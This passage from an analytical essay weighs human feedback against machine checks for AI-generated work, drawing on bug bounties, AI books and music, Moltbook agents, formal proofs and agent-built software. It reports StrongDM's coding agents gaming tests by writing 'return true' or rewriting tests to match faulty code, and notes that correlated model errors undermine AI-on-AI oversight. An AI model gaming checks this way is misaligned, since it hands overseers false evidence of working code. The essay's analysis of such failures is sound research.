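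The bounty worked much as the Automaton's designers say a market should, because it paid only for work that curl's maintainers wanted. It still attracted slop, because sending a useless report took almost no effort. Suppose a report takes five minutes to generate and an hour to disprove, and one in twenty earns $1,000. The sender makes $50 on average for five minutes' work, while the maintainers spend 20 hours for each real flaw. Refusing to pay for bad work doesn't protect customers if they must spend hours checking it first.

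These cases also involved a person who sent the AI's report to curl and could have checked it first. Many of these people believed they had found a flaw because they couldn't tell a real one from an invented one. Human feedback from people who couldn't judge the work didn't help here, just as it didn't in the experiments where people overruled a more accurate AI.

Skilled users of AI got very different results. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. The curl project also works with Aisle Research and ZeroPath, which make AI code analysis tools. These users had better tools as well as more skill, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from human screening. Stenberg blames the people who misuse AI rather than the technology.

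Later models still needed the maintainers' judgement. In May 2026 Stenberg described a scan of curl with Mythos Preview, a powerful model that Anthropic had restricted to selected users. The curl team confirmed one of the five supposed vulnerabilities. Three were false alarms and the other was an ordinary bug. Five findings are too few to judge the model by, but they took much less time to check than a large number of bounty reports.

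### Real flaws that nobody has fixed

Mythos Preview did better elsewhere. By May 2026, Anthropic had used it to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. It flagged 6,202 flaws as serious, according to longform.social, and six independent security firms had checked 1,752 of them.

| Result of the check | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real and serious | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Real, but not confirmed as serious | 493 | 28.1% |
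| Not confirmed as real | 165 | 9.4% |

About nine in ten of the flaws were therefore real before the firms saw them, compared with fewer than one in twenty of curl's bounty reports. A stronger model and a better search process probably account for the difference, which human screening can't explain. This supports the view that better AI reduces slop without more human feedback. The firms' review was still useful, since more than a third of the flaws marked as serious weren't confirmed as serious.

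A flaw report helps a program's users only when someone fixes the flaw. According to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers by May, and they had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

The 75 fixes cover only about one in seven of these flaws, partly because it was still early in the 90 days that maintainers normally get to fix a flaw before it becomes public. Some fixes may also be missing from the count, because projects don't announce every one.

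The security company VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws after five months. Anthropic had published only a small fraction of its findings, and VulnCheck found many discrepancies in the data, so the ledger does not reliably show how the backlog has changed. VulnCheck nevertheless calls AI tools such as Claude "incredibly valuable" for finding vulnerabilities.

More feedback to the AI about whether its findings are real would do little to shorten this queue, because most of them are. Better sorting would help more. If a project receives reports of a hundred flaws a month and has time to fix ten, someone who can pick out the ten an attacker could most easily use makes the reports far more useful without correcting any of them.

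## Observation and surveys: AI-generated content

Software projects have maintainers who can reject bad changes, but self-published books, songs and forum posts usually reach the public without such a reviewer. If a lack of human feedback produces slop, the slop should be easy to find there. It is harder to prove that the missing feedback is the cause, because a person may have chosen or edited what the AI made. A novelist who generates twenty drafts, keeps the best one and rewrites half of it has given a lot of feedback, while someone who uploads the first draft unread has given almost none, but most datasets would count both books simply as AI.

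### Three times as many books

Until mid-2022, about 100,000 new e-books appeared on Amazon each month. By late 2025, the number had passed 300,000. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) ran an AI detector on 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 e-books released since 2020. They counted a book as AI-generated if the detector flagged any part of the preview. The share of new releases counted as AI-generated rose from almost nothing in 2022 to more than 60% during 2025.

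Reimers and Waldfogel measured quality mainly by how many people had rated a book, which closely follows its sales. AI books had 5.9 ratings on average, and the others had 81.9. These averages exaggerate the gap because many of the human-written books were older and had more time to collect ratings. After adjusting for age and comparing books from the same category and month, they found that AI books got about 61% fewer ratings. AI books also had a lower average star rating (4.22 compared with 4.46).

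Most of the gap comes from who uses AI, since new authors and authors whose earlier books had few readers were the most likely to adopt it. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, the gap was only 35% to 40% as large, and it shrank between 2023 and 2025, apparently because the models improved. The remaining gap could exist because AI writes worse than these authors do or because they spend less time on a book when AI writes it, and a preview can't show which.

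Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, came closer to measuring the human contribution. They ran a detector on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels and matched the results with sales records:

| Text detected as AI | Share of books | Share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% |

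Novels with a little AI text had a share of sales almost equal to their share of titles, while those with a lot sold much less and made up only 10% of the top 5% of sellers. This fits the idea that human writing improves a book, but authors who leave much of a novel to AI may also be less skilled. The amount of AI text also doesn't show how much a person selected from the AI's output, since someone could choose every chapter from ten attempts without writing any of the text.

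Publishing in bulk can still be profitable. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention an author known as Coral Hart, who reportedly released more than 200 romance novels in a year and sold roughly 50,000 copies in total, or about 250 per novel. The highest-earning novel with more than 25% AI text sold 80,431 copies.

### Why readers can gain when the average falls

Lower average quality harms readers only if they read books of average quality. Suppose a reader would score ten new books 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 2 out of 10. AI then adds twenty more, of which one deserves an 8, one a 7 and the other eighteen a 1.

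| | Ten books | All thirty |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| Average of the best five | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Best book | 9 | 9 |

The average falls by almost half, but someone who reads the best five books is better off. Reading only the best one brings no gain, and picking at random leaves the reader much worse off. The gain also depends on finding the good books. If sampling a book takes five minutes, sampling all thirty takes 100 minutes longer than sampling ten.

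The real market shows a similar pattern. In categories where releases grew faster, the 200 most-rated new books each month did no better than before, but lower-ranked books did better. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books raised consumer surplus (what readers were willing to pay for books, minus what they paid) by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. Some of this gain comes from lower prices, since AI books cost $7.93 on average and other books cost $16.53.

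These estimates are fragile. The figure for 2025 ranges from 3.2% to 9.8% depending on how readily readers swap one book for another. In the January version of the paper, Reimers and Waldfogel thought AI could eventually raise the surplus by a quarter to a half. The abstract of the latest version, now called *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, describes the gain as modest and gives no percentage. The new title is more accurate, because a count of ratings shows how many people read a book rather than how good it is.

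The percentages also cover only each year's new releases, but readers can choose older books too. The model doesn't subtract the time people spend searching, either. That time could matter because, as *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) points out, buyers find it hard to judge a book before paying for it.

### Music with few listeners

Deezer, a French streaming service, checks new music with its own AI detector. In April 2026 it was receiving nearly 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 44% of all uploads, according to Vice's *How Deezer Is Fighting Fraudulent Streams*. In early 2025 it was receiving about 10,000 a day. These tracks account for only 1% to 3% of plays, and Deezer classes 85% of those plays as fraudulent, according to a company statement in NE Herald. Typically, someone has bots play a track repeatedly to collect royalties. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against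 AI music fraud* reports that 8% of plays across Deezer's whole catalogue in 2025 were fraudulent.

Plays of AI tracks by real people therefore make up only about 0.15% to 0.45% of all plays. This doesn't prove that listeners dislike the music. Deezer leaves AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists (We Rave You, *Deezer says 44% of its daily uploads are now AI-generated*, 2026), so few people will hear them, however good they are. The company itself credits its measures for the low figure. Deezer's Moussallam told Michigan Public (2025) that the company removed AI songs from playlists to see how many people chose them on their own. That measures how many people look for AI music, but it doesn't show how many would enjoy it if they came across it.

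Fraud also explains some of the slop, regardless of how much human feedback there is. A track that only bots will play doesn't have to be good, so its uploader would have no reason to reject it even after listening carefully. The Automaton's designers expect paying customers to weed out bad work, but here bots generate real revenue until someone detects the fraud.

### When polished prose stops being a good sign

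Scientists post more papers after they start using AI to write. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints (papers that authors post before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They identified AI use from word patterns in the abstracts. After adopting AI, authors posted about 36% more papers in an archive for physics, mathematics and computer science, 53% more in one for biology, and 60% more in one for the social sciences, law and the humanities.

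Kusumegi and colleagues then measured the complexity of the writing using the length of sentences and words. More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal.

Polished prose used to be a useful sign of a strong paper because it took effort and some command of the subject. Suppose there are 100 strong papers and 100 weak ones, and 80 of the strong papers are well written but only 30 of the weak ones. Then 73% of the well-written papers are strong. If AI raises the number of well-written papers to 95 of the strong and 90 of the weak, that share falls to 51%, and a reviewer can infer almost nothing from good writing.

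This explains why the sign would stop working, but not why it would reverse. Perhaps authors with the weakest results let AI do the most writing. Reviewers may also have marked papers down because the prose sounded like AI. Kusumegi and colleagues say they can't establish cause, and their data end before stronger reasoning models arrived.

They also acknowledge that their method almost certainly misses authors who heavily edit what the AI writes. The papers they class as AI-assisted are therefore mostly ones with less editing, and the comparison group includes some carefully edited AI-assisted papers. Their results may reflect the effects of editing as much as those of AI.

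Papers can also be readable but redundant. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) criticizes surveys of the same topic that overlap heavily, often in nearly identical words, and add no new insight. One overview helps a newcomer to a field, but reading a tenth with the same content only takes up time.

### Moltbook, where agents write for agents

A person decided to publish each of these books, songs and papers. Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, comes closer to having no human feedback. A person sets up each agent, typically on a free program called OpenClaw, and verifies it once. The agent then regularly fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it, reading the feed and perhaps writing a comment or post that nobody has to read.

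The agents wrote a great deal but paid little attention to each other. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the first 40 days. They found that 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads, whereas people on Reddit take part in roughly 30% to 40% of the threads they start. The agents' votes did almost nothing to separate good comments from bad ones, since 97.3% of comments got no upvote and only 1,084 got a downvote.

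Much of the activity wasn't conversation. In *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, Ayan (2026) found that 62.8% of 2.19 million posts were cryptocurrency transactions, nearly all of them short commands that claimed units of a token. These posts don't call for a reply, and only 8% got a comment, compared with 61% of ordinary posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues didn't separate the two kinds, so their figures probably make the agents' conversations look worse than they were.

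The comments were mostly poor, though. Shekkizhar and Earle (2026), in *Interaction Theater*, found that 65% of comments shared no more words with their own post than with random ones. They also had an AI model judge 2,000 comments, and it classed 28% as spam, 22% as off-topic and only 13% as substantive. They had picked these comments to cover different degrees of overlap, so the percentages don't describe the whole site, but a rough reweighting still puts the substantive share below a fifth.

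Only 5% of comments replied to another comment, but agents stayed closer to the subject in those replies. Shekkizhar and Earle think an open forum may suit the models badly, because they are trained mostly to answer one person at a time. If so, a better format could improve the comments without human review.

### How much of Moltbook people wrote

Moltbook became famous for agents that founded a religion about crustaceans and published manifestos against humanity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) argues that people were behind most of this. Security researchers had found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. To find out which accounts acted on their own, Li measured how regularly they posted, since an agent on a timer posts at steady intervals, while human prompting makes the timing irregular.

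Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous, 54.8% posted irregularly enough to suggest human prompting, and 29.9% were unclear. Li traced six themes that had attracted attention, and none began with a clearly autonomous account.

The division is rough, because an unreliable server could also make an agent post irregularly. Li's main check on the method relies on a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent had to log in again. But Li says in one place that accounts run by people came back first, and in another that the automatic ones did.

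If the division between human-influenced and autonomous accounts is even roughly right, human involvement was associated with worse content. Groups of similar posts that came mostly from human-influenced accounts contained more spam and advertising than groups mostly from autonomous accounts, and scored lower for naturalness (2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.1). This is compatible with Buterin's view that people should evaluate what AI does, because someone who tells an agent to advertise a token gives it human input without checking whether anyone benefits from the result.

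Instructions that people wrote once also had a large effect. Zerhoudi and colleagues tracked six changes to Moltbook's instruction files and found that posting limits and content filters changed the agents' behaviour immediately. Advice, such as to upvote good posts, had no effect until it became a step in the checklist. Li found that the few posts that followed the site's suggested topics, such as how an agent had helped its owner, scored higher for naturalness and got almost five times as many upvotes. However, the agents that followed the suggestions may have run on better models, so the suggestions may not explain the difference.

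AI comments may be more useful when people are there to respond to them. Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026), in *AI-human hybrid conversations*, found that discussions on Moltbook were more positive and less toxic than those on Reddit but covered a narrower range of ideas. They also had 221 students hold online discussions with or without AI agents. In the discussions without AI, 63% of participants got no reply, compared with 21% to 27% in the discussions with AI. Some of that drop is automatic if the study counted replies from AI agents. More surprisingly, the students' own comments were more varied in the discussions with AI, with an average similarity of about 0.30 instead of 0.40. With only nine discussions, differences between the topics may have contributed to these results.

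### Workslop

In September 2025, the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers about "workslop", which they define as AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* reports that 40% had received some in the past month and 53% admitted to sending it at least some of the time. Fortune (2025) reports that just under half of it passed between colleagues of the same rank.

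Recipients said they spent almost two hours on each incident. The researchers used these times and the workers' salaries to estimate a cost of $186 a month for each affected employee. For a company with 10,000 employees, 40% of them affected, that comes to about $9 million a year.

The extra cost may be much smaller. BetterUp also says that people spent 1 hour and 51 minutes on each incident, about 20 minutes more than if the sender had done the work themselves. If so, most of that time would have gone into the task anyway, and the extra 20 minutes would cost the same company about $1.6 million a year. Both figures rely on people's own estimates of their time.

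BetterUp's estimate from the survey that 15.4% of all the work people receive is workslop is also hard to believe. If 60% of workers received none in a month, workslop would have to make up almost two fifths of what the other 40% received. The 15.4% makes more sense as an average among people who had received some.

The survey's biggest weakness is that recipients had to decide what was AI-generated. They are likely to notice AI when a report is bloated or cites something that doesn't exist, and to miss it when the report is good. They may also blame AI for a colleague's own careless work. Even if they identified AI perfectly, the survey wouldn't show that AI makes work worse. Suppose a team produces 50 documents with AI and 50 without, and 10 of each are useless. AI made no difference, but the survey would count only the 10 useless documents made with AI, as workslop. A better study would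 give people documents whose origin the researchers knew, without telling them which were made with AI, as METR did with its patches.

BetterUp doesn't seem to have updated the numbers. The company's Liebscher was still quoting the 2025 ones in a February 2026 interview with AB Magazine.

The survey also doesn't show that a lack of feedback causes workslop. Every sender could have read the document before passing it on. Jeff Hancock, who directs the Stanford lab, told UNLEASH (2025) that many companies have "indiscriminate AI mandates", where leaders tell staff to use AI everywhere but give no clear guidance. An employee under such a mandate may send a poor report because the company rewards using AI but not checking the result.

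### Who does the filtering

Defenders of AI content can fairly point out that much human work is poor too. Many of the authors who adopted AI had attracted few readers with their earlier books. Self-publishing had also let far more books onto the market well before ChatGPT, and some of them became best-sellers.

Some readers also want cheap, familiar fiction. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample, novels with more than 25% AI text rose from almost no sales in early 2023 to about 20% of sales by mid-2026. None of these novels had an AI disclosure, so the sales don't show that buyers would have chosen them knowing they contained AI text.

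The most important reply is that search and ranking can hide the rest, so nobody has to read it. But Amazon's ranking depends on what readers buy and how they rate it. These purchases and ratings are human feedback that strangers give after publication, replacing what an author or editor could have given before. On Moltbook, agents did the voting, and their votes sorted almost nothing. The book market therefore shows that late feedback can still be useful, but it doesn't show that a market can work without feedback.

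Late feedback works well for books because many people can share it. If ten readers each waste an hour on a bad novel and their ratings warn off a thousand others, the filtering takes ten hours in total. A report for one colleague, a bug report for curl's maintainers and a manuscript that has just reached its reviewers have no earlier readers to warn anyone. The recipients have to do all the filtering, and the senders have little reason to care how long it takes.

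AI-generated books also seem to reduce what other authors earn. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared novels launched in 2023 and 2025 and found that revenue per book had fallen in seven of eight genres, even for novels with no AI text. The exception was fantasy and horror, where AI text arrived last and was least common. Other changes in the market could explain some of the fall. Reimers and Waldfogel, however, counted ratings across all kinds of books and found that human-written books kept their readers and that established authors were publishing more than before.

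WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, explains that streaming services pay royalties from a limited pool, so musicians lose money when fraud goes undetected. Deezer says it doesn't pay for the fraudulent plays it detects, so in those cases the company bears the cost of detection.

In science, AI-generated content takes up reviewers' time and may make it harder for unknown researchers to get a fair reading. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that reviewers who can no longer judge a paper by its writing will rely more on the author's reputation and university. That would hurt some of the people AI has helped most. In the biology archive, researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions increased their output by 89% after adopting AI, probably because writing in English had taken them so much effort.

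## Machine checks in place of human review

In most of these cases people did the filtering, whether readers rating novels or maintainers closing false reports, and it took a lot of their time. Advocates of autonomy can reasonably answer that an agent needs accurate feedback to do good work, but the feedback doesn't have to come from a person. A compiler, for example, finds a missing bracket more reliably than a programmer does, however many times it runs.

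Machine checks can also run much more often than human review. In the earlier example where a fault means redoing the work since the last check, a 100-step job took about 111 steps with a check after every ten. An automatic check after every step would reduce that to 101. Every step would then be checked, even when the agent was far from its next human review. People also aren't always better checkers than machines, as Anthropic's test with dangerous commands showed.

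### Learning from consequences

Silver and Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human judgement can hold AI back. They use the term "human prejudgement" for an expert rating an agent's action before anyone has seen its results. An agent that learns from such ratings can't discover strategies that the raters don't appreciate, so the raters' understanding usually limits its performance.

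Suppose a Go program finds an odd-looking opening that wins 60% of games, but experts rate it below a familiar one that wins 50%. Training on their ratings steers the program away from the better opening, and more ratings from the same experts won't help. Training on game results avoids this problem. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, found new strategies that changed how people play.

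Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from "grounded" rewards, which measure the results of an action. For example, a language tutor could learn from its students' exam results, and an agent designing materials could learn from the materials' simulated strength. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for proving theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by trial and error, using a program to check them. It later reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

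Silver and Sutton still see a role for human feedback. They object to having an expert rate a recipe, but they accept a report from someone who has tasted the cake. That report is a grounded reward because the person has experienced the result. Silver and Sutton also sketch a system in which a little human feedback could direct a lot of autonomous learning. The user states a broad goal, such as getting fitter, and a neural network combines heart rate, sleep and steps into a score. The agent learns mostly from the score, but the user occasionally reports how satisfied they are, which changes how the network combines the measurements.

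Silver and Sutton didn't test this system, and its signals would still be proxies. For example, a beta blocker, a common heart drug, lowers a person's resting heart rate without making them fitter. Their list of possible rewards also includes profit, sales and likes, which an agent can increase without helping anyone. Silver and Sutton expect users to correct a bad reward when they notice unwanted results, but acknowledge that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods.

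Consequences can also take a long time to appear. Silver and Sutton point out that even AI cannot complete a drug trial overnight. Machine feedback is therefore subject to the same delay that makes human verification expensive in Catalini and colleagues' model.

Buterin also discussed autonomous agents with Guillaume Verdon, who founded the computing company Extropic and posts online as Beff Jezos. Their podcast debate first aired in March 2026, according to a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), and a16z released it again in April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). Verdon defended effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", the view that people should push AI forward as fast as possible. Buterin, who favours "d/acc", also supports progress but wants more care, so that power doesn't concentrate in a few hands and people don't lose control.

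The speed of AI progress is separate from the amount of feedback on each job, since a company can develop stronger models as fast as possible and still review everything those models produce. Faster progress matters to Buterin's claim about slop mainly because it could shorten the period in which human review improves the work.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that agents can do excellent work with no one checking it along the way. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds ("blow up") when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

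If every agent ran the whole time, they did a total of 880,000 hours of work, or about 100 years. People could not have reviewed all of it and did not need to, because a computer checked the final proof.

To use a proof checker such as Lean, someone first writes the definitions and the theorem in an unambiguous formal language. The AI writes its proof in the same language. A small program then rejects the proof unless every step follows, by fixed rules of logic, from the axioms, the definitions or earlier steps. If the checker has no bugs and an accepted proof adds no assumptions of its own, the theorem follows from the definitions, even if the AI that proved it was careless or dishonest.

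This kind of check is especially valuable when agents make many attempts. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, and a checker wrongly accepts one bad proof in 1,000. Ten thousand attempts then produce, on average, one good proof and ten bad ones that pass. If the checker never accepts a bad proof, every proof that passes is good, and more attempts can only help. Gao and colleagues optimised answers against an imperfect proxy and found that more optimisation eventually made the answers worse. So it makes more sense to have 10,000 agents work on a proof than on an advertisement.

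Another result, from computer science, concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm could solve 3-SAT in 2^o(n) time, where the exponent grows more slowly than n. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core of such an algorithm on 16 October with no human input. According to Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI released its own refutation ten days later, with a proof that Lean had checked.

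Only a proof could have settled the hypothesis, because it concerns how the algorithm's running time grows for puzzles of every size. Running the algorithm on a million puzzles might show that it solves those correctly, but it could not establish how the running time grows for all sizes.

People still supplied the problems. Both were famous long before an AI solved them, so mathematicians clearly wanted the answers. An agent that picks its own theorem to prove may produce a correct proof that interests nobody.

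Someone also has to check that the formal statement means what people intended. Lean's standard library defines division by zero as zero, so 1/x = 0 has the solution x = 0, although it has none in ordinary mathematics. A person who forgets to exclude zero can therefore get a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Aletheia gave 50 correct answers to questions Erdős hadn't meant to ask, so such misreadings are a practical problem.

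Even when a statement is correct, people may also care about others. On 20 November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that blow-up can happen without any outside force, which Tao (2026) discusses in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. A proof checker can confirm both results, but it can't show which is more interesting.

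People may have supplied part of the method as well. Live Science reports that Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of taking up the approach to Navier–Stokes after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The proof is valid either way, but if Buckmaster is right, it is weaker evidence that agents can find a promising approach by themselves.

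Mathematicians also make AI proofs easier to understand. Fortnow reports that researchers posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days. In November, Khanna, Putterman and Song published a fast algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that they described the main ideas as "entirely generated by AI" and their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. This case shows that people may no longer need to supply the ideas, but because the three still verified the work, it isn't evidence that human checking is unnecessary.

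### Software that nobody has to read

Most programs have no complete formal statement of what they should do, which makes them harder to check by machine. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a small team at OpenAI spent five months building a product without writing any code by hand. Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote about a million lines, including the tests and documentation.

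An engineer describes a task. Codex writes the change, reviews it, and asks other agents to review it. It answers their comments and revises the code until they all approve it. People may review the change but don't have to, and Codex often merges it without them.

The agents rely on automatic checks as well as each other's opinions. For every change, Codex can start a separate copy of the product, click through it in a browser and read its logs. This lets the team turn a vague wish for speed into a test, such as whether the service starts in under 800 milliseconds. Other automatic checks restrict which parts of the program can depend on which, and their error messages include instructions for fixing the fault.

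Lopopolo's case for merging without waiting is that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive" when agents work much faster than people can look. He adds that this would be irresponsible in a team that produces less. His argument resembles the earlier rule for when a review pays, with the delay as the main cost. Merging first pays when

chance of a fault × extra cost of fixing it later < cost of waiting

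Suppose 10% of changes have a fault that a reviewer would have caught, fixing each fault after merging costs an extra $50, and waiting for the reviewer costs $20 per change. Merging immediately saves the team $20 per change and adds an expected $5 in repairs. But if the typical fault exposes customers' data and costs $5,000, the expected loss is $500 per change, and the team should wait.

Codex copied patterns already in the code, including bad ones, and at first the team's engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". At their average rate of 3.5 merged changes per engineer per day, an eight-hour Friday comes to about 27 minutes of cleanup per change. They could have reviewed many of the changes properly in that time.

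They then wrote their preferences down as rules and set agents to search the code regularly for violations and propose repairs. A person can review most of the repairs in less than a minute. If a rule takes an hour to write and applies to 1,500 changes, that is 2.4 seconds of human time per change. The team still gives feedback, but in a form that agents can reuse. The engineers also decide what to build and turn users' complaints into requirements. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, similarly argues that the aim should be to direct human input to where it matters most, not necessarily to eliminate it.

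StrongDM, which makes software that controls who can access what inside other companies, has a stricter policy. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, StrongDM co-founder McCarthy (2026) writes that his team's rules forbid people to write or review code.

His team first relied on ordinary tests, and the agents soon found shortcuts. One was to write "return true", which makes code report success whatever happens, so it passes a narrow test without doing any work. An agent can also rewrite a test to match its faulty code if the two are stored together.

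The team therefore replaced most tests with scenarios, which describe how a customer would use the product from start to finish. StrongDM says people define what the system should do, the scenarios it must handle and the constraints that matter. The team often stores the scenarios outside the code so that the agents writing the program can't tailor it to the scenarios. Simulated customers then act out the scenarios, and an AI judge estimates whether each attempt would have satisfied a real user. The "satisfaction" score is the share of attempts that the judge estimates would have done so. The agents revise the program in response to the results, and no person ever reads the code.

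The simulated customers need other companies' services, so the team had agents build working copies of Slack, Google Docs and several others. The copies let the team run thousands of scenarios an hour without damaging anything real. Willison (2026) explains in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* that the agents built the copies from the services' public documentation and had to make each one work with widely used programs that connect to the real service. Those programs are a good check because the agents didn't write them and can't change them to hide a mistake.

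A satisfaction score can still hide a serious fault. If the team runs 50 scenarios 20 times each and 940 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, the score is 94%. But the 60 failures could be every attempt at three scenarios, one of which is removing a dismissed employee's access. For security software, failing that scenario might matter more than all the successes.

Hiding the scenarios doesn't fully prevent misleading scores either. Suppose agents produce 20 versions of a program, each of which would satisfy users 90% of the time, and the team tests each version 200 times. Chance alone will typically give the top-scoring version a score of about 94%. A team that picks that version because of its score will overestimate its quality by about four points, even though no agent cheated. Testing the chosen version on new scenarios would reveal the error.

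### What these companies measured

Neither account measures how good the software is. Lopopolo reports that the team merged about 1,500 changes, that hundreds of people at OpenAI used the product, and that building it took an estimated tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. Regular use is some evidence that the product was useful. But Lopopolo doesn't report how often it failed, and he writes that nobody knows yet how coherent such a program stays over several years. OpenAI also sells Codex, so it benefits if the experiment looks successful.

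McCarthy gives neither an error rate nor a satisfaction score. Willison visited the team in October 2025, three months after it formed, and saw working demonstrations. The demonstrations confirm that three people built a lot quickly, but they can't show how often the product would fail for customers. StrongDM has published some of its software, including about 32,000 lines of a system for storing AI conversations, so outside programmers could review it the way METR's maintainers reviewed agents' patches.

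The machine checks are also expensive. McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day on AI, which Willison puts at $20,000 a month. At $100 an hour, the same money would pay for 200 hours of human review. The comparison is slightly unfair because the $20,000 also pays for writing the code, but leaving people out doesn't necessarily save money.

Neither company compared the same agents with and without human reviewers. The evidence from the company that He, Agarwal and colleagues followed is still better than the evidence from the other, though people there never stopped reviewing entirely.

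### When the reviewer makes the same mistakes

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that StrongDM uses AI both to write its code and to judge it. Human testers are useful partly because they make different assumptions from the programmer. If similar models write and judge the code, both may miss the same fault. The article offers no data on StrongDM's code and accepts that the code may turn out better than human code.

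There is evidence that different AI models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the errors of large, accurate models were highly correlated even across companies. Using another company's best model as the reviewer may therefore help less than expected.

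Adding AI reviewers doesn't help with faults that all of them miss. This table assumes that 10% of jobs have a fault. In the middle column, each reviewer independently catches 80% of the faults. In the last column, all the reviewers miss the same half of the faults, and each catches 80% of the rest.

| AI reviewers | Jobs still faulty, if errors are independent | Jobs still faulty, if half the faults fool every model |
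|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 2% | 6% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 5.2% |
| 5 | 0.003% | 5.0% |

In the second case, a person who caught only half of the shared faults would reduce the remaining 5% to 2.5%, which no number of AI reviewers could do. The person can do this without being a better reviewer than the models, as long as he or she misses different faults. But a test that runs the program can also catch shared faults without human help, because it works differently from a model that reads the code. OpenAI's team was therefore probably right to let agents use the product as well as comment on each other's code.

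The leaderboard results don't show how often an AI reviewer misses a fault in practice. Answering a multiple-choice question is different from checking someone else's answer, and a model may spot a mistake it would have made itself. Still, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. It also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models get more capable. If that has continued, AI reviewers now miss fewer faults, but adding a second reviewer helps less than it used to.

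Anthropic's vending business ran into the same problem with its AI boss, Seymour Cash.

### How much a machine can check

The case for leaving people out depends on how much of the job a machine can verify:

| Available check | Examples | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | A formal proof, or the factors of a large number | Whether the answer is correct | Whether anyone wanted it |
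| Partial | A program with tests | Whether the work has certain faults | Faults that nobody wrote a test for |
| None | A business strategy, or the choice of stock for a gift shop | Very little until results arrive | Almost everything |

Buterin's worry about quality mostly doesn't apply when the output can be checked completely. For example, anyone can check the factors of a number by multiplying them together, no matter how many steps the agent took to find them. People still have to choose a worthwhile question and state it correctly, but they can do both before the agent starts.

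Some software could move into the first row, because programmers can state formally what a program must do and have an AI prove that it does so. But it is hard to state every requirement. If the specification for a sorting program says only that the resulting list must be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification must also require the result to contain the same items as the original. Those two requirements are enough for sorting, but nobody knows how to write down everything that would make a booking app pleasant to use.

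When a check covers only some aspects of quality, an agent can produce a lot of work that passes but isn't good, as METR's maintainers found. Better tests would catch more of this work, and an AI can write many of them, but a person or an AI must first think to test the documentation.

When work has no independent check, developers usually have another model judge it. The judge can catch obvious failures, but it is a proxy, much like a reward model, so it is risky to let agents revise their work until the judge approves.

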